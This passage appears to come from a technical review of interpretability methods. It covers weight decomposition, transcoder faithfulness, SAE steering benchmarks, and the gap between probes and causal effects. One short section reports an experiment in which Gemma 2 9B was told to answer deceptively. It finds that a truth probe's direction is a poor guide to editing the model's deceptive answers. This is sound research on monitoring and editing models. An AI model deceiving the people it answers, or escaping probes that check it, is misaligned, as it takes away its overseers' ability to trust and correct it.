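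Vigouroux and Sharkey used this method on the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed. They chose text written in CSS, a language for styling web pages, and found 1,638 subcomponents, compared with about 10,000 in the full decomposition. A model made only of these subcomponents predicted CSS much as the original did, but failed on English and other programming languages.

Vigouroux and Sharkey also tried the method on a model about the size of GPT-2 small, with only two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which are usually completed with "np" and "pd". Deleting the subcomponents specific to one prompt removed its completion, with almost no effect on other text. When they instead decomposed the model without ordinary text, deleting any of the resulting subcomponents had large side effects. They then swapped the write directions of two pairs of subcomponents,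 and the model completed each prompt with the other's abbreviation. The decomposition was not trained for such swaps, so their success is good evidence that the subcomponents are faithful on these prompts.

The parts still depend on the chosen text. On the smaller model, the targeted method found 77 subcomponents for the two prompts, while the full decomposition uses at least 1,708 for the same prompts. This is partly because subcomponents that are always active together in the chosen text can merge into one.

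The method can also miss duplicate mechanisms. If either of two mechanisms is enough to do the same job, training may move one of them into Δ. Vigouroux and Sharkey saw this in a toy model they had trained to learn a task twice, and found preliminary signs of it in the CSS decomposition. Someone trying to delete a fact could therefore remove one copy and leave another.

### Cost and scale

The methods differ greatly in how much of a model they have decomposed.

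| Method | Largest model | What researchers studied in it | Data or compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPD | GPT-2 small | mechanisms for two sentences | two sentences |
| Targeted decomposition | about the size of GPT-2 small | mechanisms for two prompts | for CSS on the smaller model, about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition |
| VPD, by its developers | 67 million parameters | all attention and MLP matrices | about 13 billion tokens |
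| ASPD, whole model | GPT-2 small | all attention and MLP matrices | 2 billion tokens |
| ASPD, single matrix | Qwen-3-8B | one attention matrix | 2 billion tokens |
| Weight-based account of latents | Gemma-2-9B | latents of existing SAEs | no text, except to check the results |

ASPD decomposed only one matrix in Qwen, so that result doesn't show that the method can decompose a whole model of that size. Its largest full decomposition is of GPT-2 small and covers about three times as many weights as VPD's.

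Much of VPD's compute goes to its importance function. The dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues report imply that it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to decompose. They expect larger models to need larger importance functions, and suggest scaling VPD up by designing these functions and the adversarial search better. ASPD needs only an SAE-sized encoder and decoder and has no adversarial search, but it lacks VPD's check that inactive parts can be removed in any combination.

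## Which parts match the computation the model performs?

VPD's check on inactive parts is meant to ensure mechanistic faithfulness, which means that the parts compute the output the way the model does. A low reconstruction error can't establish this, because different procedures can give the same results on all the data examined. For example, two sorting algorithms can sort the same list identically using different steps.

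### A transcoder that memorizes

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example small enough to inspect. The model in it replaces each entry of its input with the absolute value, using two neurons per entry:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each entry of an input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. When Olah trained a transcoder on this data, its latents matched the model's neurons almost exactly.

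Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear many times in the training data. The model has no special rule for p and uses three neurons on it. But the transcoder learned a latent just for p, which adds

p × ReLU(λp · x − b)

to the output, where λ and b are constants. This latent writes all three ones at once, and the sparsity penalty makes one active latent cheaper than three. The latents that should have handled those three entries changed direction so that they no longer responded to p.

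A simplified version with three nonnegative entries shows the problem. The latent for p computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). The latent for the first entry computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2), and the latents for the other two entries follow the same pattern.

| Input | Model's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

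If inputs like the last one are rare, the transcoder's average error is tiny, although it computes absolute values in the wrong way.

Whether such a latent appeared depended on the frequency of p multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty. One appeared even when p made up only 5% of the data. Real text also contains repeated passages, and a language model may well memorize some of them. A latent for a passage the model had memorized would be faithful, but the transcoder's output can't show whether the model memorized the passage or only the transcoder did.

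Olah thinks that researchers, himself included, underestimated how much changed when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what an activation contains, and several such descriptions can be valid, whereas a transcoder describes how a layer computes its output and can get this wrong. An ordinary transcoder can only be so wrong, though, because it has to match its layer's real output after a single nonlinear step.

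Gradients reveal the error in the toy model. At p, raising the first entry of the input raises only the first entry of the model's output, but the transcoder's latent for p raises all three. Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians,

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

and estimated it with random vectors, because computing the full matrices would be very expensive. The latent for p disappeared, although some of the others remained slightly off. Olah calls these results very preliminary. A transcoder can also cheat by using latents with large weights that barely switch on, which changes its gradients at little cost. And a perfect match may be undesirable in a model with superposition. If a feature is spread over ten neurons, the MLP's Jacobian also contains small effects of everything else those neurons represent.

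### The gradients of real transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the same two Jacobians in Gemma 3 4B. In the layer they studied most closely, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. The similarity was the same when they used only the latents that nearly copy a single neuron, and about 0.05 when they used only the other latents.

The score of 0.3 is less bad than it looks, because keeping only the MLP's own most active neurons gives a similar score in late layers. Much of the shortfall probably comes from weakly active neurons that any sparse method would leave out. The score of 0.05 is a more serious problem, because most latents in the dictionary are not copies of neurons, and as a group they respond to small changes in the input quite differently from the MLP.

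These latents also depend heavily on their random starting values. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in those values. With 32,000 latents each, the two had about 9,800 in common, of which 7,600 were copies of neurons. With a million each, they still had only about 22,000 in common. Transcoders with very different latents can also reach the same loss. In another experiment, the latents started out pointing in the directions that the neurons read. Training reached the same loss sooner than it did from an ordinary start, and 92% of the latents ended up reading a direction similar to a neuron's, compared with 11% after an ordinary start.

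Some latents that don't copy a neuron may still be useful. When Gemma translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three neurons that each have several meanings, while the transcoder has latents that combine two to four neurons and respond only to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents the concept this way. Their test covers only small changes to the input, so it can't show the effect of removing a latent entirely.

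### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

Olah's limit on how far a transcoder's computation can differ from the model's is weaker for cross-layer transcoders. Their latents can write directly to later layers, so they can skip a step that the model performs in between.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, from the 2026 ICML conference, demonstrates this on a network that the researchers built by hand. It has four inputs, each +1 for true or −1 for false, and works out whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. The first layer computes

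e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second layer computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and c are true and b and d are false, then e, g and i are all 1. If c and d are equal, g and h are both 0, so i is 0.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any latents in the second layer. Eight latents in the first layer formed a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is "true" and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. A graph based on this transcoder would show no link from e, f, g and h to the answer, although cutting that link breaks the real network. Ordinary transcoders trained on the same data also reproduced both layers perfectly, but their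 second-layer latents read e, f, g and h.

The training loss encourages the shortcut because extra write directions add little to the usual penalty, which depends on the combined length of all the vectors that a latent writes. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, while four separate latents that each write one of these vectors have lengths that add up to 4. One possible remedy is to penalize each vector separately, but a reader who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active latents were spread over the layers.

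The toy network shows only that the shortcut is possible, because a lookup table is much easier to learn for 16 inputs than for ordinary text. The researchers also found signs of it in language models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, whereas ordinary transcoders had similar numbers in every layer.

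Their most detailed example is a software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorized, in which "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The ordinary transcoders had latents for lists of present-tense verbs. These latents also responded to such lists in 11 of 20 unrelated texts, but did not respond in any of 20 control texts. Steering against them made the model predict "selling". The cross-layer transcoder had no matching latents, and its graph suggested that the model just looks the phrase up. The steering result supports the ordinary transcoders' account, but nobody knows the true circuit.

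One reader wanted to see inputs on which the cross-layer transcoder gives the wrong answer, and argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new data. Lange, one of the researchers, liked the test but thinks faithfulness requires more. For example, repeated addition and the multiplication method taught in school always give the same result, but they reach it by different steps. This matters when someone changes an intermediate step, because the two methods then go wrong in different ways.

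Shabalin and Piotrowski offer some preliminary support for the criticism. In two public cross-layer transcoders, the more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This is weak evidence, because a feature that several layers really compute together wouldn't resemble a single neuron either. In the transcoders' favour, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* used cross-layer transcoders to find interesting structure in how GPT-2 compares numbers, which researchers had already studied by other means. But Goodfire also saw hints that these transcoders may break a mechanism down differently from other methods.

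### A language model with known parts

Researchers know the correct parts of a hand-built network, but such networks don't process language. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a small language model whose MLPs have so few active neurons that the neurons can serve as the known parts. The model has five layers and a residual state with 256 entries, and it was trained on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the largest activations stay on at any token, so the MLP's output is a sum of eight vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

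These neurons are also fairly easy to understand. A language model given short descriptions of them could tell whether a neuron was active on a new text 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary transformer that predicts text equally well. Guessing would give 50%.

The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on the third layer's MLP, with the correct number of latents and the correct number active. They measured the similarity between each neuron's write direction and the closest direction in the dictionary, then averaged over all neurons.

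| Measure | Transcoder | SAE on the MLP's output |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the true write directions | 0.709 | 0.465 |
| Normalized reconstruction error | 0.01 | 0.038 |

The transcoder did better on both measures. This surprised the researchers because the SAE's input is the vector it has to rebuild. They suggest that an SAE can reach a low error with directions that are merely convenient for rebuilding the output, while a transcoder has to reproduce what the MLP does across many inputs.

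At least part of the gap has a simpler explanation. The model picks its active neurons by multiplying the MLP's input by a single matrix and keeping the eight largest results. A transcoder encodes the same input in the same way, so it can in principle copy the MLP perfectly. An SAE has to infer from the MLP's output which eight of 8,192 overlapping vectors went into it. A single matrix and a top-eight rule may not be enough for that, even if all the SAE's write directions are correct.

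To address the objection that their MLP resembles a transcoder, the researchers repeated the comparison with 4 or 16 active latents and with two other ways of enforcing sparsity, so that the transcoder no longer had the same form as the MLP. Its similarity scores ranged from 0.559 to 0.720, each at least 1.5 times the SAE's. This only partly answers the objection, because the transcoder in all these versions is still a wide layer with few active units, like the MLP it imitates. Ordinary MLPs have many more neurons active at once, and the gradient tests on Gemma suggest that transcoders match those MLPs much less well.

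Even under these ideal conditions, a transcoder with an error of only 1% learned directions far from those of the true parts. A similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, while randomly chosen directions would score a little over 0.2.

A further experiment gives a reason to doubt that the neurons of an ordinary MLP are its true parts. The researchers trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron drew mainly on about 150 of the sparse MLP's neurons, whose meanings were often unrelated. One responded to body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time, among other things. If ordinary models are compressed in a similar way, a transcoder that recovered the original features would have few latents that resemble neurons, so it would do badly on Shabalin and Piotrowski's resemblance test. Their gradient test would be fairer, since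 it compares the latents' effects with those of the whole MLP.

### VPD and transcoders on the same model

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with ordinary, per-layer transcoders and with cross-layer transcoders on their four-layer language model. They replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the prediction loss rose for a given number of active parts.

The result could depend on what counts as one part, so they counted in three ways:

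- **Per module:** active latents in each transcoder, or active subcomponents in each weight matrix.
- **Per MLP output:** the same count, adjusted because VPD splits two matrices per MLP and a cross-layer latent can write to several MLP outputs.
- **Active parameters:** all the numbers stored in the active parts.

The last count matters because the parts differ in size. In this model, a subcomponent of an MLP matrix has 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers, a per-layer latent has 768 + 768 = 1,536, and a cross-layer latent that reads at the first layer and writes to all four has 768 + 4 × 768 = 3,840.

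VPD had the smaller rise in loss by all three counts, but it had two advantages. It was trained to preserve the model's final output, which is what the test measures, while the transcoders were trained only to reconstruct each MLP's output. It was also trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 500 million for the transcoders.

Bushnaq and colleagues removed the first advantage by training transcoders to preserve the final output too, under three conditions. In the first, each transcoder received the inputs its MLP gets in the original model. In the second, its inputs contained the errors of the transcoders before it. In the third, only one MLP at a time was replaced. They tested every version under all three conditions. The table shows the rise in loss for per-layer transcoders.

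| Training condition | Tested under the same condition | Tested under another condition |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 with earlier errors |
| Inputs with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 with original inputs |
| One MLP replaced at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 with all four replaced |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD's lead disappeared. The best transcoders did clearly better than VPD under the condition they were trained for, but much worse under the others. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of copying their MLPs. A faithful copy of each MLP would do about equally well under every condition, as VPD did.

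This is a good argument against transcoders trained on the final output. It is weaker against ordinary transcoders, which learn to predict their own MLP's real output from its real input and so have no errors to compensate for. VPD's stability is also easier to achieve than faithfulness. Its training switches random sets of parts on and off in random sets of matrices, and these conditions are similar to those in all three tests.

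VPD's directions were less consistent between runs than those of ordinary transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues ran each method several times with different random starting values and compared the resulting directions. The average best match was 0.81 for ordinary per-layer transcoders and 0.61 for ordinary cross-layer ones. For VPD, it was 0.52 for the directions that subcomponents read and 0.48 for those they write. Transcoders trained on the final output scored 0.44 and 0.35.

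Shabalin and Piotrowski hold that a real feature must reappear in a second run. Bushnaq and colleagues are less sure, because a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If it does, one run's subcomponents are only one of many equally faithful descriptions of the model's mechanisms. Consistent results can also be unfaithful, since the same bias in training would produce the same wrong parts each time.

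### Does a larger dictionary split the parts?

If a model has a fixed set of mechanisms, a good method should stop finding new parts once it has enough subcomponents to represent them all. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by running VPD with half, one, two and four times its usual number of subcomponents, a range of about 19,000 to 156,000. They counted a subcomponent as live if it was active at least once in a million tokens.

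The number of live subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 in all four runs, regardless of how many were available. (The figure of about 10,000 for the main decomposition uses a different threshold.) Sparsity and reconstruction quality also hardly changed. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their latents, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000.

This is because VPD penalizes a decomposition if switching its inactive parts back on changes the output. Suppose part of a model copies a two-dimensional vector unchanged, and a decomposition uses one narrow part for the input (1, 0) and another for (0.6, 0.8). Each part reads its own direction and writes the same direction. On the input (1, 0), the first part alone gives the correct output. But the second part reads 0.6 from this input, so switching it on adds (0.36, 0.48) and makes the output wrong. VPD therefore penalizes this split. In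 a transcoder, the second latent stays off for this input, so it doesn't affect the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared directions between small and large dictionaries. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57% of latents had more than one close match in the larger one, which suggests that they had split. For VPD, the figure was 2.7%. This comparison is biased toward VPD, because a close match required a similarity above 0.5, and the average best match for the same directions was only 0.48 even between two VPD runs of the same size. Many subcomponents may therefore have had no close match at all. The steady count of live subcomponents is much better evidence that they don't split in larger dictionaries.

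It is evidence against only one kind of error, because a method can also use too few parts and merge mechanisms that the model keeps separate. In a discussion of the paper, Bushnaq and colleagues agreed that VPD would have trouble telling circuits apart if the model used all of them at every token. VPD also hasn't always avoided duplicates, since it produced overlapping subcomponents on Gemma-2-2B.

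### How robust does a decomposition need to be?

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD's rule about inactive parts with an adversary that adjusts the strengths of these parts, step by step, to do as much damage as possible. The table shows the KL divergence between the model's original output probabilities and the resulting ones.

| Adversarial steps | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
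| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So after 160 steps, the altered model is much worse than this uniform model, even though the adversary changed only parts that VPD had marked as unnecessary. Bushnaq and colleagues state that the decomposition is not robust to this many steps.

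They still think some robustness is essential, because people need to combine explanations. Suppose the parts in set S₁ explain the model's output on one text, and the parts in set S₂ explain its output on another. A model made of all the parts in both sets should then give the right output on both texts. If it doesn't, each explanation holds only for its own text, and people can't combine them to explain the model as a whole.

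But they argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. In a model with superposition, inactive circuits add a little noise to the output. Suppose there are 10,000 such circuits, and each adds either 0.01 or −0.01 at random. Their sum is typically about 1 in size, because most of the noise cancels. An adversary that removes every negative contribution would raise the sum to about 50. This would ruin the output even if the decomposition had found exactly the right circuits.

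Their proposed practical standard is that a decomposition should withstand the removals people are likely to make, on the inputs they care about. Someone who removes the parts a model uses for biology isn't choosing them to exploit noise in a text about cooking. Their tests therefore make the adversary use the same strengths for every text in a batch, so it has to find faults that affect many texts instead of tuning the strengths to one.

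The argument against complete robustness is sound, but it doesn't fully explain the table. The adversary in those tests had to use the same strengths for all 128 texts in the batch, and it still ruined the output. By Bushnaq and colleagues' own reasoning, this suggests systematic faults in the decomposition. But the adversary could adjust tens of thousands of strengths, so it may have exploited noise that these texts happen to share. Applying the strengths found on one batch to a fresh batch would help decide between the two explanations.

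The case for combining explanations looks better. Nobody chooses the parts in S₁ and S₂ to do damage, so a model made of both sets should behave more like one with random strengths than one with adversarial strengths. Random strengths raised the prediction loss by only 0.13. But the practical standard covers fewer cases than VPD's original standard, which applied to every combination of inactive parts, including those nobody had thought of. People who plan an unusual edit therefore have to test it themselves.

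## Which parts let people change behaviour predictably?

People use a model's parts to change its behaviour in three main ways. They can add a direction to its activations while it runs, replace a layer's output, or permanently edit its weights. The first two need extra code on every run, while an edited model runs as usual.

The toy network with one neuron shows how the effects differ. When the first coordinate exceeds 2, the neuron adds twice the excess to the second coordinate, which is the output. To raise the output at (3, 1) from 3 to 5, someone could add (0, 2) to the state after the layer, replace the MLP's write with (0, 4), or change the neuron's write direction from (0, 2) to (0, 4).

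| State before the layer | Original output | Add to the state | Replace the write | Edit the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (1, 1), neuron off | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| (5, 1) | 7 | 9 | 5 | 13 |

All three edits have the same effect at (3, 1). At (1, 1), only the weight edit leaves the output unchanged, because it takes effect only when the neuron is active. This makes the weight edit useful for changing what a mechanism does, but not for producing a behaviour where the mechanism is off.

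With an SAE, people often steer by fixing a latent's activation z at a chosen value α. If they keep the SAE's reconstruction error, the state changes to

h′ = h + (α − z)d

where d is the latent's write direction. With α = 5, this adds 5d when the latent is off but only 2d when its activation is 3. With α = 0 it is an ablation, which changes nothing where the latent is off. Ablation is therefore selective in a way that steering is not.

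Most of the evidence concerns adding directions to states. Young's test on recurrent models replaced one memory write with a latent, and setting a channel of an image classifier to zero also replaces a write. ASPD's deletions in GPT-2 small were weight edits.

### The AxBench dispute

In 2025, Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, a benchmark for steering, and reported that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs. The task is to make a model work a given concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The score is the harmonic mean

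3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

which counts as 0 if any rating is 0. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give an example in which they forced on a latent for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. With ratings of 2, 2 and 1, this answer scored 1.5.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that Wu and colleagues steered with the wrong latents. People usually choose a latent by looking at the texts that activate it, but amplifying a latent that detects a concept doesn't always make the model write about that concept. One latent in Gemma 2 responds to the word "primary". When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". Amplifying a latent for hair had the intended effect, and the model wrote a sentence about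 a girl whose hair was a mess.

To tell such latents apart, they list the 20 tokens that a latent's write direction promotes most. They then amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and compute

output score = P(with the latent amplified) − P(without), where P = (1 − r/V)p

Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, r is its rank, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The hair latent scored 0.81 and the "primary" latent 0.000005. Latents with high output scores were mostly in the last third of the layers, which fits Liu and Deng's finding that latents with a clear effect on output tokens are more common in late layers.

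The table shows AxBench scores on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. LoRA trains small additional weights, LoReFT trains small edits to the activations, and ReFT-r1 learns one direction per concept. DiffMean uses the difference between average activations with and without the concept.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
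| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

With the strictest filter, SAEs scored about three times as high as in the original study, and higher than ReFT-r1 at layer 31. But three quarters of the gain at layer 31 appeared in the rerun before any filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that their sample of instructions may have differed or that the judge may be unstable. At layer 20, most of the gain appeared only after filtering.

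The filtered scores also average only the latents that passed the filter, while the other methods were scored on every concept. A higher average doesn't help someone who needs a concept whose latent failed.

Jørgensen and Hansen changed more of the procedure. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics, and looked for latents whose activity predicted a tag. They dropped rare tags and latents with low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent, whereas by their account Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all. They again used Gemma 2 9B, but at layers 17 and 32.

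For several forums, SAE steering scored about as high as the LoRA result from AxBench. It therefore beat the weaker baselines but not prompting, which also improved with the new labels, perhaps because they were simpler. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random latents that kept their existing automatic labels, the scores were mostly in line with the original ones. This suggests that much of the improvement came from the better latents and labels. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so its benefit may overlap with that of better labels.

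The procedure needs labelled data, and learning without labels was a main attraction of SAEs. It also did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well. Some scores may be too low because the judge sometimes missed a concept. For example, it gave a concept score of 0 when a latent for Spain made the model write a code comment in Spanish.

Together, the replies show that Wu and colleagues underestimated what well-chosen SAE latents can do, but they don't refute the practical advice to try a prompt first. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as controlled damage, more useful for checking what a latent does than for running a product.

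### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

People could skip much of this testing if they could rely on interpretability scores to find SAEs that steer well. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured each SAE's interpretability by how well a language model could predict when its latents are active, and its steering by the AxBench ratings.

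The SAEs' rankings by interpretability and by steering performance had a Kendall's tau of 0.298. Tau is roughly the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Tau was highest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54 at an L0 of about 50). At an L0 of 320 or more, none of the results was clearly different from zero.

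Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence. For the k most likely next tokens, they compute

C = −(1/k) Σ log p

with and without the amplified latent, and prefer latents for which C changes most in either direction. This raised steering scores by an average of 52.5% over selection by output score. Among the selected latents, the link between interpretability and steering disappeared.

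These results show that an SAE's interpretability score is a weak predictor of how well its best latents steer. They don't show that an easily explained latent is a poor choice for steering, because they compare whole SAEs, each represented by the average of 100 latents.

### Readable features that are not causes

A feature can predict behaviour without causing it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* in which two coordinates of a state are always equal and the output equals the second. A probe that reads only the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1, but adding 1 to that coordinate alone doesn't change the output.

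No amount of ordinary data can reveal this, since the two coordinates never differ. Guo and colleagues prove a general version: if an edit moves the state in a direction that the observed states never vary in, observations of states and outputs alone can't determine the edit's effect. Gradients can, at least for small edits. For an edit Δ, the estimated average effect is

α(Δ) = E[Δ · ∇F]

where F is the output and E is the average over prompts. When Δ removes a latent's write, this is the latent's contribution with the sign reversed.

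One study compared gradients and probes on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using tasks such as recalling capitals and simple arithmetic. Among ablations that changed the output, gradients predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases, and probes in 17 to 35%. The probes' score looks worse than guessing partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. The probes read only the last token, and many of the latents were active only at earlier tokens.

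The gradient estimates were fairly accurate when Guo and colleagues steered by a latent's maximum observed activation, but at five times that strength, the error was more than half the estimate for most latents. People often steer at several times the maximum, so they need to measure the effect at the strength they plan to use.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a safety-relevant probe that separates true statements from false ones. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements and told it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". They then ranked the SAE latents at layer 20 by how closely each latent's write direction matches the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer is to each latent. The top 100 of each ranking shared only 12 latents, though chance would give fewer than one.

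They then removed 16 latents at a time and measured how often the answer changed and how far the probe's reading moved relative to its original size.

| Latents removed | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
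| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Editing the latents closest to the probe's direction moved the probe's reading three times as much as editing those on both lists, but changed half as many answers. A probe's direction is therefore a poor guide to which latents to edit. The first row limits this conclusion, because its latents were also chosen using the probe and without gradients, but their selection took into account how active each latent was. Removing the probe's whole direction from the state changed 18.1% of answers, so the probe's direction captures something the model uses.

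Whether a latent is active also explains why sensitivity did so poorly here when gradients did so well for Guo and colleagues. Removing a latent that is off does nothing, but its gradient can still be large. Tiwari and colleagues ranked latents by the gradient alone, whereas Guo and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the size of the edit.

Changing the answers also did not make the model more honest. In a run with 800 statements, removing 16 latents from both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The edit predictably biased answers towards "False", but it did not turn deception on or off.

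In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct errors in medical triage. Qwen 2.5 7B read 400 patient cases, and its answers flagged 45% of the 144 that involved a hazard. A probe on its internal states scored a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98.2% of the time (an AUROC of 98.2%).

Basu and colleagues found 3,695 SAE latents associated with hazards. They fixed the top 20 at their average activation in the cases the model got right, and later at twice that value. This corrected none of the 79 missed hazards and disrupted none of the 65 correct detections. Adding the average difference between the states for detected and missed hazards worked better. At the highest strength, it corrected 19 missed hazards and disrupted 4 correct detections.

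This is weak evidence against SAEs in general. Basu and colleagues trained theirs on only 62,662 activations, while other projects use billions. Their SAE was also hardly sparse, with about 1,455 of its 16,384 latents active per token. Fixing random latents changed no detections either, which suggests that the intervention was too weak.

The gap between the probe and the answers is also smaller than it seems. A better program for reading the model's answers raised detection from 45% to 73%. The probe may have partly learned to recognize where a message came from, because doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazards for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A classifier that only told these two sources apart would have an AUROC of about 83%. The result still shows that a probe can detect errors accurately without providing a way to fix them.

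### Training features to predict later features

Like Gradient SAEs, Sparse-to-Sparse learning (S2S), which Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) introduced in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, changes how the latents are trained instead of selecting among them afterwards. It trains each layer's latents to predict those of the next layer. Each layer has an encoder and a decoder, and training has two phases:

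1. The latents at each layer learn to predict the next layer's whole state, with 64 active at a time. At the last layer, they learn to preserve the model's output probabilities.
2. Training then continues with 32 active latents, from the last layer back to the first. At each layer, the decoder predicts the next state, and the next layer's encoder turns this prediction into latents ẑ. Training minimises ‖ẑ − z‖², where z holds the latents that the same encoder finds in the real next state.

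The second phase links each layer's latents to those of the next layer, and through them to the output. Unlike end-to-end training, it doesn't have to pass the error back through the whole model. On one A100 chip, training for Gemma 2 2B took about 12 hours with S2S, 8 with an ordinary SAE and 50 with an end-to-end SAE.

Kaneko and colleagues compared S2S with seven other methods on eight models of up to about 2 billion parameters. They steered the models towards positive or negative sentiment and towards truthful answers. They first adjusted the steering strengths so that each method changed the model's output probabilities by the same amount. This is a fairer test than comparing each method at its own best strength, because a method can't score higher just by changing the output probabilities more.

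The table shows results for GPT-2 Large. Sentiment shift is the average change in the probability that a classifier gives to "positive". The last column shows how much further the output moved from the original when the researchers removed the most active latents at one layer.

| Method | Sentiment shift | Effect of removing top latents |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.146 | 0.089 |
| Transcoder | 0.155 | 0.125 |
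| TopK SAE | 0.162 | 0.112 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| End-to-end SAE | 0.174 | 0.191 |
| Crosscoder | 0.178 | 0.175 |
| S2S | 0.197 | 0.229 |

S2S was best in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and steering task. On GPT-2 Large, every method that uses several layers or the final output steered better than the methods that use one layer at a time. This supports the argument that you can't tell from a state alone which directions matter for behaviour.

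The test is a limited guide to editing a model in use. Steering ran through the sparse parts at every layer, which replaced the model's original states. Kaneko and colleagues measured each gain against the same method's unsteered version, so the gains leave out the damage this replacement had already done. They also didn't compare steering with prompting.

### Editing a weight by hand

VPD allows a different kind of change, because people can edit what a subcomponent writes without changing what it reads. Bushnaq and colleagues used this to make their small language model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". Making "o" more likely after every colon wouldn't work, because most colons don't begin an emoticon.

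They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that were active on the first character of emoticons and hardly anywhere else. They chose one, kept its read direction v, and replaced its write direction u:

W′ = W − (u + αû)vᵀ

û is the direction that raises the score of "o", scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. The minus sign is needed because this subcomponent's reading is negative on emoticons. For example, with α = 3 and a reading of −2, the edited subcomponent writes 6û.

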